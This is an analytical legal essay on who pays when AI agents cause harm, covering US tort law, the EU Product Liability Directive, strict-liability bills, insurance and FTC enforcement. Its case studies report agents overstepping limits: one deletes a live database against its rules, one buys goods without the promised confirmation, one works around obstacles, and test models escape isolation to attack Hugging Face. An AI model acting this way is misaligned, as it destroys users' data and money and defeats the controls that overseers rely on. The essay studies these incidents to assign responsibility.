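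The argument that AI is a service applies to agents as much as to chatbots. Customers rent an agent by the month, it often runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can change it overnight. In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). But an agent also resembles a product, because the developer supplies the same one to thousands of customers and no professional exercises judgement for each of them. The usual reasons for strict liability also apply, since the developer is best placed to find flaws and can spread the cost of accidents across its prices. These considerations seem a better basis for deciding the question than whether customers download the software.

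### What have courts decided in the suits against OpenAI?

The courts have mostly decided procedural questions. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a group of California suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group contains twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. In late May the court had still not decided whether ChatGPT is a product, and the name of the proceedings doesn't settle that question.

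In a related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. On 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the case in favour of a state suit over the mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The strict liability claims therefore continue, but he ruled only on the overlap between the two cases. In July a New York judge declined to hear a lawyer's state product liability claims against OpenAI after dismissing the rest of the lawsuit, according to Mealey's.

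In March, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive social media features that harmed young users. The verdict shows that jurors will find fault with software design, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* still describes California's courts as undecided on whether such features are products.

### Does the reasoning extend to lost data and money?

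Product liability may cover only part of the client's loss. These chatbot cases concern death, suicide and psychological harm. Product liability also covers damage to property other than the defective product, but the economic loss rule generally excludes purely financial loss. The client's $60,000 claim therefore depends, as it does in negligence, on the unsettled question of whether deleted files are property. If they are, they count as other property, because they were never part of the agent. The client can't make the same argument for the $18,000 cloud plan, because the agent damaged nothing by ordering it.

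Contract terms also matter more when nobody is hurt. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller of new products can't use a disclaimer to defeat a claim for harm to a person, but there is more room for disclaimers when the loss is to property. A developer's liability cap might therefore restrict the firm's claim for its own $40,000 of records. The cap doesn't bind the client, which can sue as a bystander. A woman allegedly harmed by a ChatGPT user is doing so in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

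Nippon Life, an insurer that lost money because of ChatGPT, alleges that the chatbot helped a person without a lawyer interfere with a contract and abuse the court process. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* notes that the insurer treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services rather than as the manufacturer of a defective product.

### Who counts as the manufacturer?

In the PocketOS incident, Cursor built the finished product and Anthropic supplied its most important component, the model. A component maker isn't automatically liable for everything its customers build. Under the rule in *Garcia*, it is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration created the defect.

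Conway allowed the claim against Google to proceed on that basis. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology to Character.AI's design and supplied computing services the app needed to run. Conway added that it wouldn't have been enough for Character.AI to use technology similar to what Google had already made public. A model developer that sells standard access to thousands of app builders falls between these two situations.

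Anthropic could argue that Cursor decided which commands the agent could run without approval. Cursor could answer that the tendency to work around obstacles came from the model, and point out that Anthropic had found that tendency in Claude Mythos Preview. A plaintiff avoids this dispute when one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI did with Operator.

A deployer that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer or seller, so strict product liability wouldn't normally apply to PocketOS or the cloud-bill firm, though they could be liable for negligence or breach of contract. Strict liability could apply to PocketOS if it had built the agent into the software it supplied to rental firms. Hugging Face would also have trouble bringing a strict product liability claim against OpenAI, because OpenAI was testing the models that attacked it, not selling them.

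### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which will soon apply, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, extend this to software used over the internet and treat AI developers as manufacturers.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December itself covered by neither the new directive nor the old one of 1985. Agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software, and courts may have to decide when an update is big enough to count as a new product.

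A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products, so an agent's access to email or cloud storage would be relevant. A later, safer version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

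Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an agent released in 2027 to free up space in her family's storage account, and it deletes ten years of photographs. She would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive gives her considerable help:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
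- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. After the incidents of 2026, that would be difficult to prove for an agent that deletes the wrong files. The directive bars contractual limits on this liability, so a $100 cap in the developer's terms of use would have no effect on her claim. A court could still reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

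The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and, according to the recitals, data used even partly for work.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's live database, as at PocketOS | No | The claimant is a company, and the data is professional |
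| A freelance photographer's client files | No | The claimant is an individual, but the data is professional |
| A family's photographs | Yes | The claimants are individuals, and the data is private |
| A traveller's extra costs after a rental firm loses a booking | No | The traveller has lost only money |
| An unwanted purchase, such as Fowler's eggs | No | The buyer has lost only money |

Even the family may not receive much. The directive covers material losses, which would include the cost of recovering the photographs, but family pictures have almost no market value, and compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. If a free backup restores everything, there may be no material loss.

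If a defective model made the agent defective, the model's developer is jointly liable with the company that built the agent. If either is based outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or that company's authorised representative in the EU. A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect the volunteers behind a tool like OpenClaw but not a company that sells the model it runs on.

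Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The new directive doesn't bind the UK. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the 1985 directive, and it is unclear whether that Act covers software supplied on its own.

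A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have done more for businesses. It would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, and let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. A European company in PocketOS's position therefore has to rely on its contracts and on national negligence law.

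## Can a careful developer still be made to pay?

Under current American law, a careful developer usually doesn't have to pay a stranger whom its agent harms. The main exception is for defective products, and even there, whether a design counts as defective depends mostly on what was reasonable. In October 2026 the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asked, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents harm third parties. If reasonable care can't eliminate that risk, some victims will go uncompensated because nobody was careless.

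Suppose again that one deletion request in 50,000 wrongly destroys $100,000 of data. A 48-hour undo prevents 90% of those losses, and a confirmation step for large deletions prevents half of the rest, which leaves one loss per million requests. If no further precaution is worth its cost, a developer whose agents make 50 million such requests a year has taken reasonable care. Its agents still cause 50 losses a year, totaling $5 million, and the victims cannot recover any of that from the developer by suing for negligence.

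In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) similarly argues that agents may cause harm even when nobody was grossly negligent in designing or deploying them. The example is OpenAI's Operator, which bought eggs despite a safeguard.

Strict liability would make a developer pay for damage its agent caused even if the developer had been careful. Courts already impose it for a few unusually dangerous activities, and several bills would extend it to AI.

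### Abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a modern version to activities such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute's 1977 Restatement gives judges six factors to weigh:

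| Factor | Testing models for hacking ability | Ordinary office use of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Low per run, but labs do many runs | Low per task |
| Harm likely to be great | Possibly, if a model reaches a hospital or a bank | Usually limited to the user's own accounts and data |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed | Narrow credentials and backups remove much of it |
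| Activity is uncommon | Yes | No |
| Unsuitable location | Depends on how well the test is isolated | No |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, since tests reveal dangers before release | No |

Using AI agents for office work fails most of these tests for abnormally dangerous activity. Driving kills many people, but courts do not treat it as abnormally dangerous, largely because almost everyone does it. AI agents are becoming common too. Li cites a PwC survey of 308 senior American executives in which 79% said their companies were already adopting them.

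Hacking tests are a closer case, and the third factor would probably cause the most argument. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough.

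If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, this reasoning would create a problem for both sides. Showing that basic isolation would have prevented the break-in would help Hugging Face prove negligence, but it would also give the court a reason to refuse strict liability. If OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, OpenAI would have a stronger defense against the negligence claim. But that defense would also suggest that care could not have removed the risk, which supports strict liability. Plaintiffs may make both claims in the alternative, so the contradiction is more of a problem for OpenAI.

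The Institute's 2010 Restatement reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A judge who followed this version would disregard the value of safety testing. That would help the plaintiff, but the physical harm requirement would be a serious obstacle.

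### Why the limit to physical harm matters

The 2010 Restatement defines physical harm as injury to people, land or tangible property. An activity must threaten physical harm to qualify as abnormally dangerous, and the plaintiff must have suffered such harm to recover damages.

Hugging Face might fail at both stages. It would have to argue first that a hacking test endangers physical things, for example because a model could reach a hospital's equipment, and second that its own compromised servers were damaged property. A negligence claim would also require the second argument, and the cloud-bill client would have the same difficulty with its deleted data.

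The doctrine would therefore be most useful if an escaped model disabled something like a power station and people got hurt, which has not happened yet. It would help the owner of deleted data even less in England, where the modern rule in *Rylands* protects only interests in land.

### Bills that ask whether a human would be liable

A bill in New York and a series of bills in Rhode Island would make a developer liable, however careful it was, if a human who did what its AI did would have been liable. What's Up Newp (2025) reported that Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of the Rhode Island legislation, asked who is responsible when an AI system "does something harmful that the user never intended", a description that fits an overhelpful agent well.

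Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York bill, *A8833* (New York State Senate, 2025). According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, it applies to models that cost more than $100 million to train and makes the company that first trained the model strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using it. Liability covers only conduct by the model that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, and excludes intended conduct.

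In the PocketOS incident, the defendant would be Anthropic, not Cursor, assuming Anthropic's model cost enough to train. The car rental firms might qualify as non-users. In the cloud-bill example, the client could claim for its $60,000, but the firm could not claim for its own $40,000.

Conversion requires an intentional act, and an AI model may have no intentions. Under Rhode Island's bills, the court presumes that the AI had the required mental state if a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but under Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) it cannot argue that AI systems are "incapable of having mental states".

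The presumption would greatly help the cloud-bill client. Someone who typed a command to delete the client's files would normally have intended to delete them, so the court would presume that the agent did too. The client would not have to show that anyone at the developer knew the files existed. Including crimes in the test could also help Hugging Face. Using a leaked token to enter its servers would be a crime if a human did it deliberately, so a law like this could create civil liability even where prosecutors could not charge the developer under the CFAA.

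Christopher Gilrein (2026), of the technology trade group TechNet, testified in March 2026 that this presumption "improperly anthropomorphizes" AI. That objection seems weak, since a court can compare the model's conduct with a person's without believing that the model has a mind. His stronger objection is that a developer would be liable for modified versions of its model that it knew nothing about, which could discourage companies from releasing models openly. Another state bill summarised by BillTrack50 partly addresses this by making the developer liable only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the system was at fault.

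This condition could, however, defeat the cloud-bill client's claim against the developer. The firm left an administrator's credential in an old file, and if that counts as fault, the developer is not liable. The client would then have to sue the firm for negligence. That is reasonable if the firm can pay, but the client gets nothing if the firm is insolvent.

Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a developer avoids strict liability if it proves that its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. A competent technician who deleted a folder after making sensible checks would not be negligent, so the developer of an agent that did the same would not be liable under the bill. The developer's liability is therefore closer to an employer's liability for its staff than to strict liability for explosives, because it depends on the agent's conduct, regardless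 of how careful the developer was.

The 2025 bill has a second defence, for a "capabilities failure", which seems to mean that the model lacked ability rather than misbehaved. The two can be hard to tell apart. An agent that deletes a live database may have failed to predict what the command would do, or it may have predicted the deletion and run the command anyway. Developers would have an incentive to describe every incident as a capabilities failure.

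The 2026 bill makes the human standard an "absolute defense" that extends to "the common law or existing statutes". Read literally, this could leave some victims worse off than they are today. If an agent made an error that a careful person might also have made, the victim could lose an ordinary negligence claim even if they could prove that the developer carelessly skipped a confirmation step.

Neither state has made much visible progress. Bores's bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 9 June 2025. Rhode Island's Senate version went to the Senate judiciary committee in February 2025, according to LegiScan's *RI S0358* (2025). The House received the new version on 27 February 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026). In August 2026 Scott still described both states, along with California, as moving towards such a rule. New York's and Rhode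 Island's legislative terms end around the turn of the year, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### What would Congress change?

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. The bill defines an AI system as a "covered product", so victims would no longer have to argue that software is a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous or defective products.

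For that last kind of claim, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The only exception is harm caused by a substantial modification to the system. But the victim must still prove that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, so the bill would not cover every loss an agent causes when no one is at fault.

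The bill would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The cloud-bill firm did neither. Another provision would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability under the Act. The firm could use this provision to challenge the $2,400 cap on what its developer owes it.

The AI LEAD Act, listed on congress.wiki as S. 2937, is a Senate bill that has not become law. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn included a title with matching section headings in a much larger draft bill, according to the text from her office. S. 2937 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

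The SAFE AI Act would go further by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Lack of intent is the developer's best defence under the CFAA, but under this Act it would help establish liability. The rule's scope would depend on whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, the rule could also cover agents that users deliberately misuse. If it is the user's, the rule would mainly cover overhelpful agents and perhaps hijacked ones.

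Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs emphasised civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than victims. She described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, which means a state could also adopt its own strict liability rule. By 4 December the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before mid-2028.

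Representative Lori Trahan has a separate draft bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Nicholas Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor, October 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for states. It would not require victims of catastrophic harm to prove negligence or a defect, and it would ban contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer. None of the 2026 incidents looks catastrophic, so the model bill would probably not have helped their victims.

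The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive has led to new calls for legislation in Europe. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the case for a renewed European approach.

### The case for strict liability

Courts can only fault a company for omitting a precaution that someone can identify. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on research into why its models work around obstacles, and this would prevent 20 losses of $100,000 each. The research is worth doing, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove that an experiment nobody carried out would have worked. Under negligence law, the developer could skip the research with little risk of liability. Under strict liability, it would have to pay $2 million for the losses, so it would have a reason to do the research.

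A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI laboratories should ask how to make their systems safe, rather than which formal steps will stop a regulator from proving a violation.

There is also a fairness argument. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that people owe each other a kind of care that machines cannot give. On this view, someone who leaves that care to a machine fails in this duty, even if the decision was reasonable, and should compensate the people the machine harms. This argument applies most directly to deployers. The firm in the cloud-bill example delegated the care of its client's data, but the developer had no relationship with the client.

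Strict liability would also simplify trials, since victims would not need internal emails or an expert on reasonable testing to prove carelessness. They would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm, which may require the developer's logs, and show that the law compensates their kind of loss. A strict liability statute that kept the economic loss rule would do little for a company that had lost only business.

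### Objections and replies

Dean Ball argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that who bears liability has shaped American innovation as a whole. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that the effect on innovation is the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that it only makes developers pay for harm they cause. If a system does more good than harm, its developer should be able to pay and still make a profit.

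That reply assumes that developers can charge for most of the good they do. Suppose an agent is worth $25 a month to its user and another $20 to other people, and causes $30 of harm. Ignoring running costs, society gains $15. But the developer can charge the user no more than $25 and would have to pay out $30, so it would withdraw the agent. Ramakrishnan calls benefits like the $20 to other people "externalized benefits". They are probably large for free research tools and small for an agent that cuts one company's cloud bill, so the objection is stronger for the research tools.

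If developers always pay, users have less reason to remove stray credentials or keep backups. Legislators can limit this by reducing a careless victim's damages, letting the developer recover a share from a careless user, or restricting claims to non-users, as New York's bill does. A fault condition like the one in the third state bill goes further than necessary, because it can leave an innocent client without a claim against the developer.

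Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue against any uniform rule. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the kind of AI and the harm. This seems right for agents, since one that runs hacking tests creates very different risks from one that manages an inbox. But the same model can do both jobs, so the parties would argue about which category applies.

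A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability beyond that amount has little effect on its behaviour. Developers above New York's $100 million threshold could pay for most losses like those of 2026, but not for a catastrophe. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, which would pay fixed benefits without proof of fault and replace state tort claims for the harms it covered. Haykel also considers no-fault compensation, which can reach victims quickly but deters carelessness only if contributions rise with the risk each company creates. Another answer is to require developers to buy insurance.

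### What do insurers cover?

Several types of insurance can cover damage by an AI agent. Cyber insurance typically covers restoring the policyholder's own data and some claims over data breaches. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers clients' claims over mistakes in a service. General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to tangible property. In Li's example, an agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, which would lead to an E&O claim. An agent that leaks its credentials would lead to a cyber claim.

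In the cloud-bill example, the firm would look to its cyber policy for its own $40,000 of records and to its E&O policy for the client's $60,000 claim. The cyber insurer might object that there was no break-in, because the firm's own agent used a valid credential. Some policies cover accidental deletion as well as attacks, so coverage depends on the policy's wording. The $18,000 plan is probably uninsured, since it is an ordinary business expense that the firm didn't want.

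General liability insurance would help less than its name suggests. The standard American wording has long stated that electronic data is not tangible property. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest one removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, which Verisk defines to include systems that create text or code. An agent that writes and runs commands fits that definition fairly easily.

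These exclusions change little for deleted files, which such policies mostly didn't cover anyway. They matter more where an agent causes physical harm, for example by switching off a warehouse's refrigeration to save electricity. Insurers can choose whether to use them, so two businesses with the same agent may have very different coverage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has also drafted a much broader AI exclusion for other kinds of policy, including E&O. If the cloud-bill firm's E&O policy contained it, the firm might have to pay the client's $60,000 itself.

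Liability policies also usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended. This exclusion should not apply to damage by an overhelpful agent, because no person intended it. A law like Rhode Island's could give an insurer a new argument, since the court would presume that the agent acted intentionally. The developer would answer that the law presumes the model's mental state, not the company's.

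Pricing insurance is the harder problem. Li points out that agents leave little record of what they did and may behave differently each time, which makes losses difficult to predict. Compulsory insurance would work only if insurers would sell enough cover at a price developers could pay. Requiring detailed logs could help, because insurers could then see which safeguards reduce claims and charge less to companies that use them.

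## What can consumer protection agencies do?

Consumer protection agencies can make a company change how it designs, tests or sells an AI agent, but they are less effective at recovering victims' money. The main American agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Private parties can't sue under section 5, so neither the firm in the cloud-bill example nor its client could use it directly.

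Section 5 of the FTC Act avoids two obstacles that defeat many private claims. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm, and purely financial injury counts, so the economic loss rule doesn't apply.

### An agent that promises to ask first

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, takes this test from earlier court decisions. A claim is material if it is likely to affect people's choices, such as whether to buy the product. The FTC need not show that the claim deceived any particular person, and a company can be liable even if it honestly believed its own advertising.

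Suppose a developer advertises an agent that "always asks before it buys or deletes anything", and the agent sometimes doesn't ask. The claim is clearly material, because people would rely on it when deciding whether to give the agent a saved card or a folder of photographs. If the agent fails to ask once in 50,000 times and takes 50 million such actions a year, it takes 1,000 of them without approval. That makes "always" hard to defend, even if the developer argues that nobody expects software to be perfect.

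A single failure is weaker evidence of deception. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so its lawyers would ask for the developer's test results. After OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking him, OpenAI said the agent was supposed to ask first. Whether OpenAI had deceived customers would depend on what it had told them and how well it had tested the safeguard.

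Developers' terms of use warn that an agent may not act as the user intended, but this warning is unlikely to correct a misleading advertisement. Under a policy statement on AI that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026, a disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and a company can't just put it in fine print (Inside Privacy, 2026).

The proposal is mainly about companies that design AI systems to pursue undisclosed objectives, such as ideological ones. It treats inaccuracies that result from technical limitations as less of a concern. This could offer some reassurance to a developer that had promised nothing specific, because an overhelpful agent pursues the user's own goal, even if it does so badly. It would not help if the developer had promised a confirmation step, because the FTC would be objecting to the promise.

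### An agent with a known habit of destructive shortcuts

A company can break section 5 without misleading anyone if its practices are unfair. Under the Act, the FTC must show that the practice does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, that they have no reasonable way to avoid that harm, and that the benefits to them or to competition don't outweigh it.

Imagine a household agent that deletes whole folders when storage runs short. The developer knows this from complaints but keeps selling it unchanged.

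- **Injury.** Each family may lose only a few hundred dollars' worth of files, but a small loss to many people can be substantial.
- **Avoidability.** Customers could keep backups, but they have little reason to guard against a habit they've never heard of. A clear warning and an easy way to turn deletions off would help the developer here.
- **Benefits.** The result depends on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is selling the agent at all, the benefits may be large. If it is selling the agent without a confirmation step, the only benefit is the time customers save by not answering questions.

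The closest precedent is *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), in which children had bought virtual items inside apps with their parents' saved cards, at first often without a password. A federal judge held that billing the parents without their informed consent was unfair. Amazon pointed to its parental controls, but the judge found that many parents had no reason to know that a free app could lead to charges. An agent with a saved card creates much the same problem, although its user, unlike those parents, has at least given it a task.

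### Can the FTC get the money back?

After the Amazon case, more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds, but the FTC would now have to seek such refunds by another route. It had relied on section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender ordered by a lower court to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) doesn't authorise monetary relief.

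| Situation | What the FTC can obtain |
|---|---|
| It takes a breach of section 5 straight to court | An injunction, but no refunds |
| It wins an administrative case first, then goes to court | An order on future conduct, and refunds if a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| The company broke a specific FTC rule | Refunds, and civil penalties if the company knew or should have known |
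| The company broke an earlier FTC order | Civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 for each violation |
| The company settles | Whatever it agrees to pay |

Something close to a mental element therefore matters again when the FTC asks for refunds. A developer might have to repay customers if it kept advertising its confirmation step after hundreds of complaints, but probably not if it had merely tested the step too little, even if its advertising was deceptive.

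No FTC rule specifically covers AI agents, so a first case would probably end in an order or a settlement about future conduct. Such an order can last 20 years, and the threat of penalties gives the company a strong reason to comply. Congress could restore the FTC's old power, and *FTC oversight hearing* (2026) lists a bipartisan push to do so among developments to watch.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has stronger powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, order compensation, and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Those powers protect individuals, so they wouldn't help a business like PocketOS.

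### What does the FTC think about AI agents?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, wants companies to be held responsible for what their agents do. At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Ferguson also suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests result in hacks.

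Ferguson's conclusion is consistent with the law, which doesn't treat software as a defendant, but his description doesn't fit an overhelpful agent very well. He said that when companies blamed a system for escaping human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. OpenAI did tell its models to find and exploit software flaws, but by its account nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Brinsa notes that the PocketOS deletion also doesn't fit Ferguson's description neatly, because that agent broke its written rules while using access people gave it.

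Under section 5, the FTC can challenge the company's own practice, such as running hacking tests without making sure the test environment is sealed, so Ferguson doesn't have to show that the agent obeyed an order.

Chairman Ferguson's conference remarks are not formal guidance and bind nobody. Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP on 2 October, describes no new rule or guidance on agents but thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard". On this view, companies will need logs that show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Keeping such logs is sensible because investigators will ask for them. But TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) quotes Ferguson himself objecting to agencies that announce "de facto rules" through supposedly nonbinding statements.

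Companies can create enforceable standards for themselves by making public promises. Leading developers agreed to voluntary safety standards at a White House meeting on 29 September, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can enforce commitments like these. The FTC would treat a broken promise as possible deception, so it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

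The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). According to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, a senior official said Ferguson had been worried about the companies even before the Hugging Face attack. The official said the agency would seek information and testimony from executives, including at METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used to investigate incidents independently. The newspaper calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents, though Alabama had announced a state investigation in August.

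On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and let the agency gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. A spokesperson confirmed the demands the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each is more than 50 pages long and calls for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. That person said outside AI organisations would receive demands later.

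These demands appear to be the latest public step. In them, the FTC doesn't accuse either company of breaking the law, but its request for marketing materials suggests that it is considering deception as well as unfairness. If a company told customers that it kept dangerous tests isolated while its own staff knew of escapes, a case could centre on comparing its advertising with its incident records.

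### Do Rytr and DoNotPay fit this position?

Ferguson's present position is mostly consistent with what he wrote in 2024 as a minority commissioner. The FTC had accused Rytr, a company with more than 40 AI writing tools, of giving its users the means to deceive, because one tool could write customer reviews. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer such a tool. Ferguson dissented, pointing out that the complaint didn't identify any false review that had been published. Under the same theory, he wrote, the makers of pencils and smartphones would break the law because someone might use their products for fraud. He would hold the provider of a tool with lawful uses responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the tool to violate section 5.

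Under his chairmanship, the FTC set aside the Rytr settlement in December 2025. It found in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint hadn't adequately alleged any injury to consumers or weighed the tool's benefits.

According to Brinsa, Ferguson supported the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which it brought on the same day as the Rytr case. DoNotPay had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. Unlike Rytr, whose customers would have published any false reviews, DoNotPay made the claims itself.

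An overhelpful agent is closer to DoNotPay's chatbot than to Rytr if its developer advertised a safeguard that didn't work. If the developer advertised nothing, neither case is a close match. Ferguson's knowledge requirement in Rytr concerned providers that help someone else deceive, but the user of an overhelpful agent hasn't deceived anyone. In the Hugging Face incident there was no separate user, because OpenAI ran the agents. The FTC would instead have to accuse the developer of an unfair practice of its own.

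That makes the new investigation compatible with Rytr, but the agency will have to meet the standard it set when it cancelled that settlement. It must identify an injury to consumers and compare it with the benefits of testing a model before release, which are considerable.

Ferguson's view of the agency's role is a greater source of tension. He told members of Congress that the FTC would "address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. In April 2026 he argued that the agency shouldn't serve as an overarching AI regulator, according to Koenig (2026), *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. Responding to the July attack would fit the first statement, since the problem had already arisen, but an order telling a laboratory how to isolate its tests would look much more like general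 AI regulation than a false advertising case would.

### What are the states demanding?

Every state has its own law against deceptive trade practices. Many resemble section 5, and state courts often follow the FTC's interpretations. *AMG* doesn't limit these laws, so a state attorney general can often seek refunds and civil penalties for a first violation. Most also let consumers sue. Massachusetts lets businesses sue too, and doubles or triples their damages if the violation was wilful or knowing. If the cloud-bill firm were in Massachusetts and the developer had knowingly advertised a confirmation step that didn't work, a claim under this law could be better than one for breach of contract.

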